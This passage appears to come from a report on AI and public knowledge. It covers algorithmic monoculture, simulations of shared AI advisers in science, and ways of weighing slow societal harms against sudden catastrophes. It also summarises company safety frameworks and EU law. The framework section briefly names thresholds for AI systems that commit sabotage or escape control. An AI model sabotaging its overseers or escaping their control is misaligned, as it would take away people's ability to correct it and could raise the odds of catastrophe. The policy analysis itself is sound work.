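A shared adviser can make a group's decisions worse even if it is more accurate than any adviser the members had before. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

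Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, the average value of a firm's hire works out as follows:

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
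|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.236 each, although they would each have got 1.241 if both had kept their own rankings. A second, independent ranking gives the firms another chance to notice a good candidate whom the first underrated, and they lose that chance when they use the same one. Two newspapers that asked the same chatbot which of the week's tips to investigate would be in a similar position.

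The loss in this example is under half a percent, so the theorem is better evidence that such a loss can happen than that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan has also become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that firms will look for independent information when it gives them an advantage. They cite a proof that firms free to choose their rankings always achieve at least half of the best possible total. That guarantee still allows a serious loss, though they say the loss is usually much smaller.

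They add that one algorithm can combine many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made slightly better hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates than when each used its own. They did worst when they all shared a single ordinary estimate. But someone has to keep producing the separate estimates, and firms may stop paying for them once a cheap shared one exists.

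Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may fail to explore. Nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform future customers, so an algorithm that serves each customer well will keep recommending whatever has the best record. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options. As in the ulcer example, people ended up wrong about the better option more often when everyone could see all earlier results than when they were split into separate groups that saw only their own results. A shared algorithm could deliberately recommend neglected options, but its users might then prefer a competitor that didn't.

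### Scientists who all ask the same AI

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens when researchers share an AI adviser. Each of 100 research teams has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. A team developing a drug, for example, decides how to screen molecules, which animals to test on and how to involve patients. In the main results, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team can hurt another.

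In every round, a team either looks at its most successful neighbour, tries changing one decision within its own expertise, or asks the AI. The team adopts a change only if its score improves. The AI advises on ten of the 20 decisions. It tells every team to copy those ten from the current best team, regardless of how the asking team has made the other ten. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI.

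The AI reduced diversity by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions two teams typically differed on over the whole run. Nearly all the communities eventually agreed on one strategy anyway, so the AI mainly shortened the period in which teams tried different strategies.

It also brought substantial gains in the first tenth of the run. Teams with expertise in only five of the 20 decisions kept a small part of that advantage to the end. Among teams with expertise in 15, the early gains often turned into losses, because these teams could have found better strategies themselves if they had kept exploring. A real community that evaluated its AI tools after a year might therefore see only the benefits.

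The outcome also depended on whether the AI's ten decisions could be separated from the other ten. If the two sets were nearly independent, moderate use of the AI continued to help until the end. If they were closely connected, the AI barely helped at best, and heavy use did harm.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Having the AI pick at random among the top tenth of teams helped only with separable problems. Fitting the advice to each team's other decisions helped much more widely, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. But this version of the AI knew how every change would turn out, which no real system does. The simulated teams also recognized bad advice at once, while real researchers may need years to discover that a method was wrong, so the harm outside the simulation could be greater.

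### Agreement as progress

Mill thought that the number of undisputed doctrines would grow as humanity improved, and that this narrowing of opinion was both inevitable and indispensable. He still regretted losing the opponents who make people defend their beliefs, and wanted teachers to find a substitute. A chatbot could serve as that substitute quite well if a student asked it to argue the other side.

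Some of the views that might be lost are also harmful. The belief that vaccines cause autism adds to the variety of opinion, but children would be safer without it. The chatbot conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories presumably made people's beliefs more alike. Most people would call that a success, though a measure of diversity that counts false claims would record a loss.

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) count only valid answers when measuring diversity. They define coverage as the share of all valid answers to a question that a system gives, and call coverage narrow when the number of valid answers given falls below a threshold that depends on the situation. Mathematicians have about 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but when the researchers asked leading models ten times for a proof, the models gave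 only Euclid's. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

Kirsten and colleagues also distinguish this from representing different groups of people. An answer about rent caps could quote a landlord, a tenant and an economist, all talking about construction. Every group would be represented, but the answer would still leave out most of what they know.

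They don't think systems should always maximize diversity, because people often need a single standard answer. They worry about narrowness mainly when people are learning or comparing options, or when millions of users get the same few examples. The definition works well for proofs because mathematicians agree on what a valid proof is. But people disagree about which considerations are valid when judging rent caps, so whoever draws up the list has already settled part of the argument.

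### Does diversity beat ability?

A more ambitious claim is that diversity can matter more than competence. Hong and Page (2004) tested this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, using simple programs that searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each program had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It jumped ahead by one of those distances whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none of them did. In a group, the next program continued from that point.

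A group of ten programs chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5 out of 100, while a group of the ten that did best alone reached 92.6. The best programs had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that under certain conditions a random group beats a group of the best, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability."

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction adds the assumption that no two solutions have exactly the same value. The theorem also assumes that wherever one program gets stuck short of the best solution, some other program can improve on it, so a group containing every program will always find the best solution. The proof compares this group with many copies of the single best program, which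 all get stuck at the same points. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible. They did worse than the typical random group, so she attributed the original result to randomness.

The dispute continues. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* says that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but that her point about randomness is valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation and calls for clearer ways to measure it. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (Barrett, 2025) argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

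Thompson seems right that the result depends mostly on the assumption. Nobody has shown that for every bad housing policy there is a resident who can see how to improve it. But one of her objections, that no employer can hire fifty copies of the best applicant, is weaker for AI than for hiring. Millions of people can consult copies of the same model. Its answers vary somewhat from one conversation to the next, but a second copy will often miss what the first one missed.

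### Before and after the evidence is in

Diversity is most useful while people are still finding things out, because people who hold a minority theory collect evidence that the majority wouldn't look for. Once that evidence has been collected, continued disagreement does harm. A doctor who still treated every ulcer with antacids in 2005 would have left many patients ill when antibiotics could have cured them. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes that the mechanisms that sustain diversity can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

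People can't always tell when an inquiry is over. Palmer's study looked like the end of one, and a chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1960 would have accurately reported the consensus that acid was to blame. A reasonable precaution is to keep the losing theory on record along with the reasons it lost. This takes little effort, and it doesn't require a chatbot to present smoking as an open question. The chatbot only has to explain, when someone asks, how researchers ruled out the alternatives.

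Evidence also can't settle every question. Economists may eventually agree on how much a rent cap reduces construction, but a city would still have to decide how much new housing to give up so that existing tenants can stay. That decision is a value judgment, so there would still be a case for a variety of views even if every chatbot recommended the same trade-off.

### What could prevent recovery

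Ulcer research went wrong for about thirty years. It could recover because the old reports of bacteria were still in print, a few doctors had kept using antibiotics, and laboratories still had the right stain. A population that had narrowed its ideas by relying on AI would likewise need surviving records, practices and tools to recover.

People might lack the skills to undo a loss of diversity. Researchers at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% afterwards. The drop came within months, though the patients may have differed, and the study doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. People can revive a lost skill. The US Navy dropped training in navigation by the stars in the 2000s, then brought it back in the 2010s, partly because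 an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. That was fairly easy because manuals existed and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. If every school had dropped the subject at once, the Navy would have had a harder time.

News outlets are harder to bring back. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005. Most of those closures came before chatbots, so AI didn't cause them, but it could make recovery harder by reducing the number of readers who reach news sites. When the Pew Research Center tracked 900 US adults' browsing in March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Part of that gap may reflect the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Hundreds of online local news sites have opened in recent years, though mostly in and around cities. Even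 where a new site opens, the town will still lack first-hand reporting on council meetings from the years when it had no reporter.

Archives can preserve what closed outlets published, if someone maintains them. Pew found that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps copies of many lost pages, but AI has made that work harder. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive's copies. Good records can make even a very old loss reversible. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years before its revival in the late nineteenth century, and millions now speak it from childhood. The revivers had a huge body of text and many people who could already read it, which learners of Eyak don't have.

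Dependence on a few suppliers can last even when switching is easy. Anyone can change their search engine in a minute, yet about nine in ten searches go through Google. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021. But dominant products can lose their position. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had over 90% of the browser market in the early 2000s and later lost nearly all of it, though Google's Chrome now has about two-thirds.

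With AI, the supplier can also take away the older version. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. It withdrew the model again in early 2026. Openly available models are safer in this respect because people can keep their own copies.

The last obstacle is that people may not know anything is missing. Researchers who interviewed three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California found that the oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The young fishers had never seen the earlier abundance, so they had less reason to want it back. Records can show people what was lost. In photographs of prize catches at Key West, Florida, people look equally pleased over the years, but the average trophy fish shrank from about 20 kilograms in the 1950s to about 2 kilograms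 in 2007.

Chatbots can still produce much of what their answers leave out. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models for further names, or for several at once, every model they tested gave more valid names than it did when it answered the ordinary question repeatedly. However, about a fifth of the repeated requests produced no new valid name, and with one older model, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid. Asking for more also helps only people who think to do it. The first answer looked complete to the tenant, who didn't type "what else should I consider?" and so missed a follow-up that might well have mentioned eviction.

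Researchers can look for gaps on her behalf if they have something to compare the answers with. Peter and colleagues could do this for climate topics because the companies had also released the base models. Most leading companies don't release theirs, so outsiders can't run the same check on the chatbots most people use.

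## Methods for weighing slow, diffuse harms against sudden ones

Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars to spend on reducing AI risks and can afford only one of two projects that look worthwhile. The first would try to find out which topics the leading chatbots leave out, without access to the companies' base models. The second would help hospitals replace their encryption before someone exploits the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. The several methods for making such a choice often disagree, usually because the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured.

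### Expected loss

The usual starting point is expected loss: the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be each year and by how many years it would last. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an imminent disaster that would kill 100 million people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 million × 40, or 80 million years of life. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that poor public information will make life 1% worse for a billion people, starting in 20 years and lasting for 30. That expected loss is 0.4 × 1 billion × 0.01 × 30, equivalent to 120 million years of life, so the slow harm has the larger expected loss on these invented numbers.

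Many economists discount future losses, counting them for less the later they come. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the slow harm shrinks to about 43 million years and the sudden one to about 46 million, so the sudden harm becomes the larger one. The comparison also depends on the time horizon. Without discounting, the slow harm totals zero over the first 20 years, equals the sudden one over 40 years, and exceeds it over any longer period.

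Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how much such assumptions can affect a result. It models when to launch an AI far more capable than people, if the launch might kill everyone but success would greatly extend people's lives. The model counts only people who are alive today. If they can expect 40 more years without this AI and 1,400 with it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%, which is 1 − 40/1,400. If success would give them only 60 years, the limit is 33%. The best launch date also depends on the discount rate. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 1% of its current level each year, launching immediately is best without discounting, while waiting 29 years is best at a 3% discount rate.

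Counting future generations makes extinction look far worse. According to Goff (2025), Bostrom's case for this rests on the premises that two equally happy people are twice as good as one and that happiness in the distant future matters as much as happiness today. Someone who accepts both will consider even a small chance of extinction, or of a slow but permanent decline, worse than almost any harm that people can recover from.

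The probabilities are the weakest input, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that discussions of these risks rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could become catastrophic. Breaking a scenario into steps shows people where they disagree, but small disagreements about each step can produce a large one about the overall probability. If a catastrophe requires five steps, its probability is about 17% when each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, but only 3% when each has a 50% chance.

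### Erosion as a risk multiplier

Bales argues that a society weakened by slow harms would cope worse with sudden ones. One way to model this is through the hazard rate, the chance per year that a disaster happens if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of a disaster within T years is:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.5% and erosion multiplies it by 1.02 each year, so that it reaches 0.51% in the second year and about 1.3% in the fiftieth. The table compares this case with one without erosion and one where erosion continues but better defences cut each year's hazard by a fifth.

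| | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No erosion | 2.48% | 22.2% |
| Erosion | 2.58% | 34.6% |
| Erosion with better defences | 2.06% | 28.8% |

Over five years, erosion adds only about 0.1 percentage points, and the defences prevent about five times as much risk as stopping the erosion would. Over 50 years, erosion adds about 12 points, and stopping it prevents about twice as much risk as the defences do. The two prevent the same amount of risk over about 23 years. Two people who agree on all these numbers could therefore fund different projects if only one of them expects very capable AI to transform the world within five years.

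The result also depends heavily on how erosion develops. If the hazard stops rising after ten years, as it might if the effects of repeated nudges level off, erosion adds less than four percentage points over 50 years. If the hazard rises by 0.2% of itself each year instead of 2%, erosion adds about one point. If AI improves public knowledge enough to reduce the hazard by 1% of itself each year, the 50-year risk falls from 22% to 18%. Nobody has measured the rate at which the hazard changes, and the optimists and pessimists disagree even about whether it is positive.

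A single rate for all disasters is also too crude, because bad information probably hinders a vaccination campaign much more than it hinders work that a few specialists can do.

### Harms too small to notice

These calculations assume that tiny harms add up. If an answer that omits eviction makes no noticeable difference to the tenant, someone might argue that it does no harm, and that a million such answers do none either.

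Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if its own effect seems negligible. He illustrated this with a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. In the second version of the case, as Sanchez describes it, each torturer turns a dial that increases the current through all thousand machines by too little for any victim to feel. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can say that turning one dial hurt nobody.

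Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to solve the problem by looking at single acts. Many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't change the order, but one in 25 leads the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order therefore has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which is an expected harm of one chicken.

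That calculation assumes the customer doesn't know the count. Kagan accepts that someone who knew that the day's purchases wouldn't trigger an order could buy a chicken without causing expected harm. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Julia Nefsky cites a related objection by Mark Budolfson, that suppliers may keep enough slack for a well-informed customer to be confident of being far from any trigger. Politics has slack too. If a council is certain to reject a rent cap by nine votes to none, the chatbot won't change the vote by softening the tenant's post.

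The torturers' case is harder because no single dial seems to trigger anything. Kagan argues that such a case can't exist. Suppose someone asks the victim at every level of current, "Are you in pain?" The answer is no at level 0 and yes at level 1,000, so it must change somewhere, even if only from a confident no to a hesitant one. At that level, the victim can feel the difference.

Nefsky, who calls these situations "Collective Harm Cases," disagreed with Kagan. In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) summarizes objections that replies like Kagan's may rely too much on people's reports of what they feel and on disputed views about vague words. Elga offers an argument that avoids these problems.

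Suppose a lottery sets the machine to a level from 0 to 999, each equally likely. Adding one level to every outcome makes the range 1 to 1,000. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, this change should be harmless, because it adds exactly one level whatever the draw. But the new lottery is clearly worse, because it replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of no discomfort with the same chance of horrible discomfort and leaves levels 1 to 999 as likely as before. So either some single step does make the victim worse off, or it is sometimes wrong to do something that is certain to leave a victim no worse off.

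Parfit's account gives a good reason to count harms that nobody notices, but it doesn't show how large they are. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles such harms better. If a pollutant gives cancer to one person in a million and 50 million people breathe it, regulators can expect about 50 cases without knowing who will fall ill. To make a similar estimate for chatbots, researchers would need to know how much harm a given amount of exposure causes. The best evidence so far measures only how much of a change in opinion remains a month after one conversation, which is far less than they would need.

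The puzzle about individual acts also applies only partly to AI. The torturers are a thousand people deciding separately, but a single company decides how to train the chatbot that answers a million tenants. Each answer may do very little, but the training decision determines their combined effect.

### Many slight harms against one grave harm

Even if small harms add up, some people think they should never outweigh a grave one. It seems wrong to let a patient die in a hospital cyberattack so that a billion people can have slightly more varied emails.

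*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) defends adding up small benefits across people. It quotes Parfit on the view that people should give one person an extra year of life rather than any number of others an extra minute. Suppose a community of a million people faces this choice once for each member. If it always chooses the year, everyone gains one year, which is less than the 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, that everyone would gain if it always chose the minutes.

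This argument works best when the people who lose in one round gain in the others. It is weaker when the harm is death, because a person who dies in a catastrophe can't receive the small benefits later. It is also weaker when one group bears the grave harm and another enjoys the small benefits, as might happen if poor countries suffered most of the damage from cyberattacks.

The dispute over how to weigh slow harms against sudden ones matters less if slow harms make disasters more likely, because then reducing either kind saves lives. It matters most for harms that stay small for every person, such as duller writing or a narrower choice of news.

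### The value of waiting to learn

Extra caution makes sense when a decision is hard to undo. Economists can calculate how much by using quasi-option value, which is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. The method is based on work by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of clearing a forest for farmland, but it applies just as well to decisions that affect information.

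Suppose a city library is considering throwing out its old newspapers and relying on an AI service that answers questions about local history. Throwing them out saves 10 units of money this decade and 10 in the next. Keeping them is worth 4 this decade. In the next decade they will be worth 30 if the service proves unreliable, which has a 40% chance, and 2 if it doesn't. The library has three options:

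| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw them out now | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Keep them permanently | 4 + (0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 2) = 17.2 |
| Keep them for a decade, then decide | 4 + (0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 10) = 22 |

If the library compares only the first two options, throwing the newspapers out is better. Waiting is better than either, because the library can decide after learning whether the service is reliable. The quasi-option value is 2, the difference in value between waiting and the better of the other two options. This result doesn't depend on the library being especially risk-averse. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) reports that, under certain conditions, including an option value has the same effect as discounting future benefits less steeply. That would favour acting against slow harms.

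But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. People learn a lot about AI by using it. A library that never tries the service may know no more about it in ten years, so a trial that keeps the newspapers safe would be better than waiting.

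Delay can also close off options. In the OECD's example of climate policy, governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. Similarly, a government that waits ten years for evidence about AI summaries may find that the local newspapers have closed. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it.

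Few studies estimate quasi-option value, and its importance varies among them. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about a polluted Iowa lake, the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water. For AI's effects on public knowledge, a rough calculation like the library's may be the best anyone can do.

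### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow the longer people stay in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer people live without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that one hits. Taking longer over a transition doesn't in itself increase a step risk. Bostrom's working paper on superintelligence compares a state risk to untreated heart disease, which carries a small risk of death every day, and a step risk to an operation that might kill the patient at once.

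Poor public information is mostly a state risk. Each year that people distrust their officials is another year in which a rumour could start a bank run, so it is better to fix the problem soon. Building AI that surpasses people is more like a step risk, and postponing it makes sense if people use the extra time to make it safer.

Erosion can also increase a one-time risk, such as that from the arrival of very capable AI. Suppose that arrival carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and erosion raises that risk by a relative 2% each year. If the AI arrives after five years, the risk is about 11%. That added percentage point is about ten times what erosion added to the steady hazard over the same period. Someone who expects very capable AI soon could therefore have good reason to care about slow harms, provided that better public information would make the transition safer.

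*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) includes both kinds of risk in a model of economic growth. It discusses the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils," a unique period in which civilization will either become stable or perish. If so, it would make sense to focus on the kinds of erosion that could affect decisions during that period rather than those that would take a century to matter.

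### Precaution and the problem of scope

Someone who distrusts all these estimates might prefer a precautionary principle. Stefansson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as the standard version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective prevention when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that part of the motivation is historical, because people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage.

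The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't work well for risks that build up. Roughly, it rules out policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify whether to judge each decision separately or a whole series together. Suppose 100 proposed uses of AI each add a 0.05% risk of disaster, and a regulator wants to keep the risk below 1%. Each proposal easily passes on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 4.9%.

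Vredenburgh thinks that applying the precautionary principle to each use of AI separately would probably justify going ahead, since the benefits are significant and the extra risk is tiny, but that applying it to all the uses together would justify caution. The threshold is also likely to be vague, so nobody could identify the decision that crossed it. The same problem can arise with sudden harms, because each model in a series of slightly more advanced ones could add a little to the chance of a catastrophe. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change, and therefore doubts that precaution will lead them to ban dangerous AI.

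Vredenburgh was commenting on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about how humanity might survive AI. In their reply, the three accept that accumulating risks are politically difficult, and add that a ban in Europe would do little if the United States and China kept developing AI. But they think the principle, applied ideally, would still require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes AI harder to remove from society, so a careful regulator would also count that indirect risk. If the total risk keeps growing, it eventually passes the threshold, even if people can't tell exactly when.

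Their reply shows that the principle can give a consistent answer, but a regulator needs a way to find it. One remedy is to cap the total risk and count every approval against the cap, as a carbon budget does for emissions. In the example, the regulator would stop after 20 approvals, because the 21st would take the total just over 1%. This requires estimating the risk from each use. People might be able to do that for a model that could help with cyberattacks, but they have no basis yet for estimating how much risk a slanted summary adds.

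Vredenburgh's more practical suggestion is to test the system as a whole. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its problems didn't lead to stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop a similar test for society's vulnerability to AI. A city might run a flood drill in which some AI summaries give the wrong evacuation route, and measure how long residents take to find the right one. Repeating the drill every year would help show whether the city's vulnerability was growing, which is the most important unknown in the hazard-rate model.

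### What an extra dollar would achieve

The foundation only needs to know where its money would do more good, not which problem is worse. Charities influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, often compare problems by their scale, how little others spend on them (neglectedness) and how much progress extra work would bring (tractability).

Suppose solving problem A would be worth 100 units and solving problem B would be worth 20. People already spend a billion dollars a year on A and ten million on B, so an extra million raises spending on A by 0.1% and on B by 10%. If each 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of A but only 0.02% of B, the extra million is worth 0.01 units on A and 0.04 on B. It does four times as much good on B, even though B is smaller and harder to solve, because B is so neglected.

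If B were ten times harder still, the money would do more good on A. This sensitivity to difficulty is a serious problem for comparing the foundation's two applicants. The foundation can probably estimate how many hospitals a given sum would protect, but a study of missing topics would reduce harm only if a company changed its chatbot in response and the change affected what people thought or did. The method also assumes that problems are separate, so it would need adjusting if better public information made other problems easier to solve.

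*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. For urgent risks whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends assessing systems before release and being ready to intervene afterwards. It also calls for regular reviews, because a risk can become more or less pressing as AI and its safeguards change. This approach is easier to apply, but it leaves out how much others are already doing about a risk. It could also fail for slow harms, which may be irreversible by the time they look urgent.

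### Whether the two concerns compete

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes this advice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), by contrast, argues that slow harms receive less attention because a single catastrophe is easier to imagine and describe. If people can worry about only so much, warnings about extinction might make them care less about harms that are already happening.

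In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

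Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group considered these harms much more likely than catastrophe. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it.

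This is fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't immediately make people worry less about other risks. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and the researchers didn't ask specifically about slow changes in what people read and believe. The ratings of impact are also hard to interpret, because people gave existential risks about the same score as present harms, although a catastrophe for all humanity would presumably be far worse than biased decisions or lost jobs.

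Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or." Mowshowitz goes further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, arguing that people who worry about one AI risk usually worry about others too. People who care mainly about extinction may even engage the public better by talking about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk haven't led to lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about effects on their own lives, such as job loss or damage to their mental health.

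People can worry about several problems at once more easily than they can divide money or working time among them. The foundation can't spend the same dollar on hospitals and chatbots, and a parliament that spends its session on one bill may not get to another. Some projects would serve both purposes, though. From the flood drill, the city would learn how to respond faster to a sudden disaster and whether AI summaries were making its response worse.

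## How laws and company policies treat slow and sudden harms

Governments and AI companies face a version of the foundation's choice, and their rules show how they have made it. Most AI rules so far require someone to act when there is an incident, such as a cyberattack, or evidence that a model can cause one. A slow change in what people read or believe rarely meets either condition.

### What makes an AI company act

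The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. One covers models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. The fourth covers AI that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

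Like Bales's argument about erosion, the sabotage threshold treats raising the odds of a later disaster as a serious harm in itself. But it applies only if an AI system could sabotage something. A million honest, slightly slanted answers might also raise those odds without coming near the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. The 2023 version tracked persuasion as such a capability, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. This framework covers part of the same subject under "harmful manipulation," meaning the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons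 and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

The same document defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Suppose slanted answers about mortgages cost 20 million people $100 each. The total would be $2 billion, but it would not meet the threshold because no single incident caused it. OpenAI could still count this as severe harm, because its definition is open-ended.

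Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to covering changes in belief. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. A slight shift in everyday posts would not meet this threshold.

Thresholds can make a company act quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began preparing a new version of its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path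 to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. None of the three companies has a comparable threshold for a gradual shift in public opinion.

AI companies' choices have also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

### Which EU rules apply

Two EU laws matter most for AI-mediated information. The AI Act regulates AI models and their uses, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, although *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes it as not yet in force. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the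 power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Most rules for high-risk uses were originally due to apply that month too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

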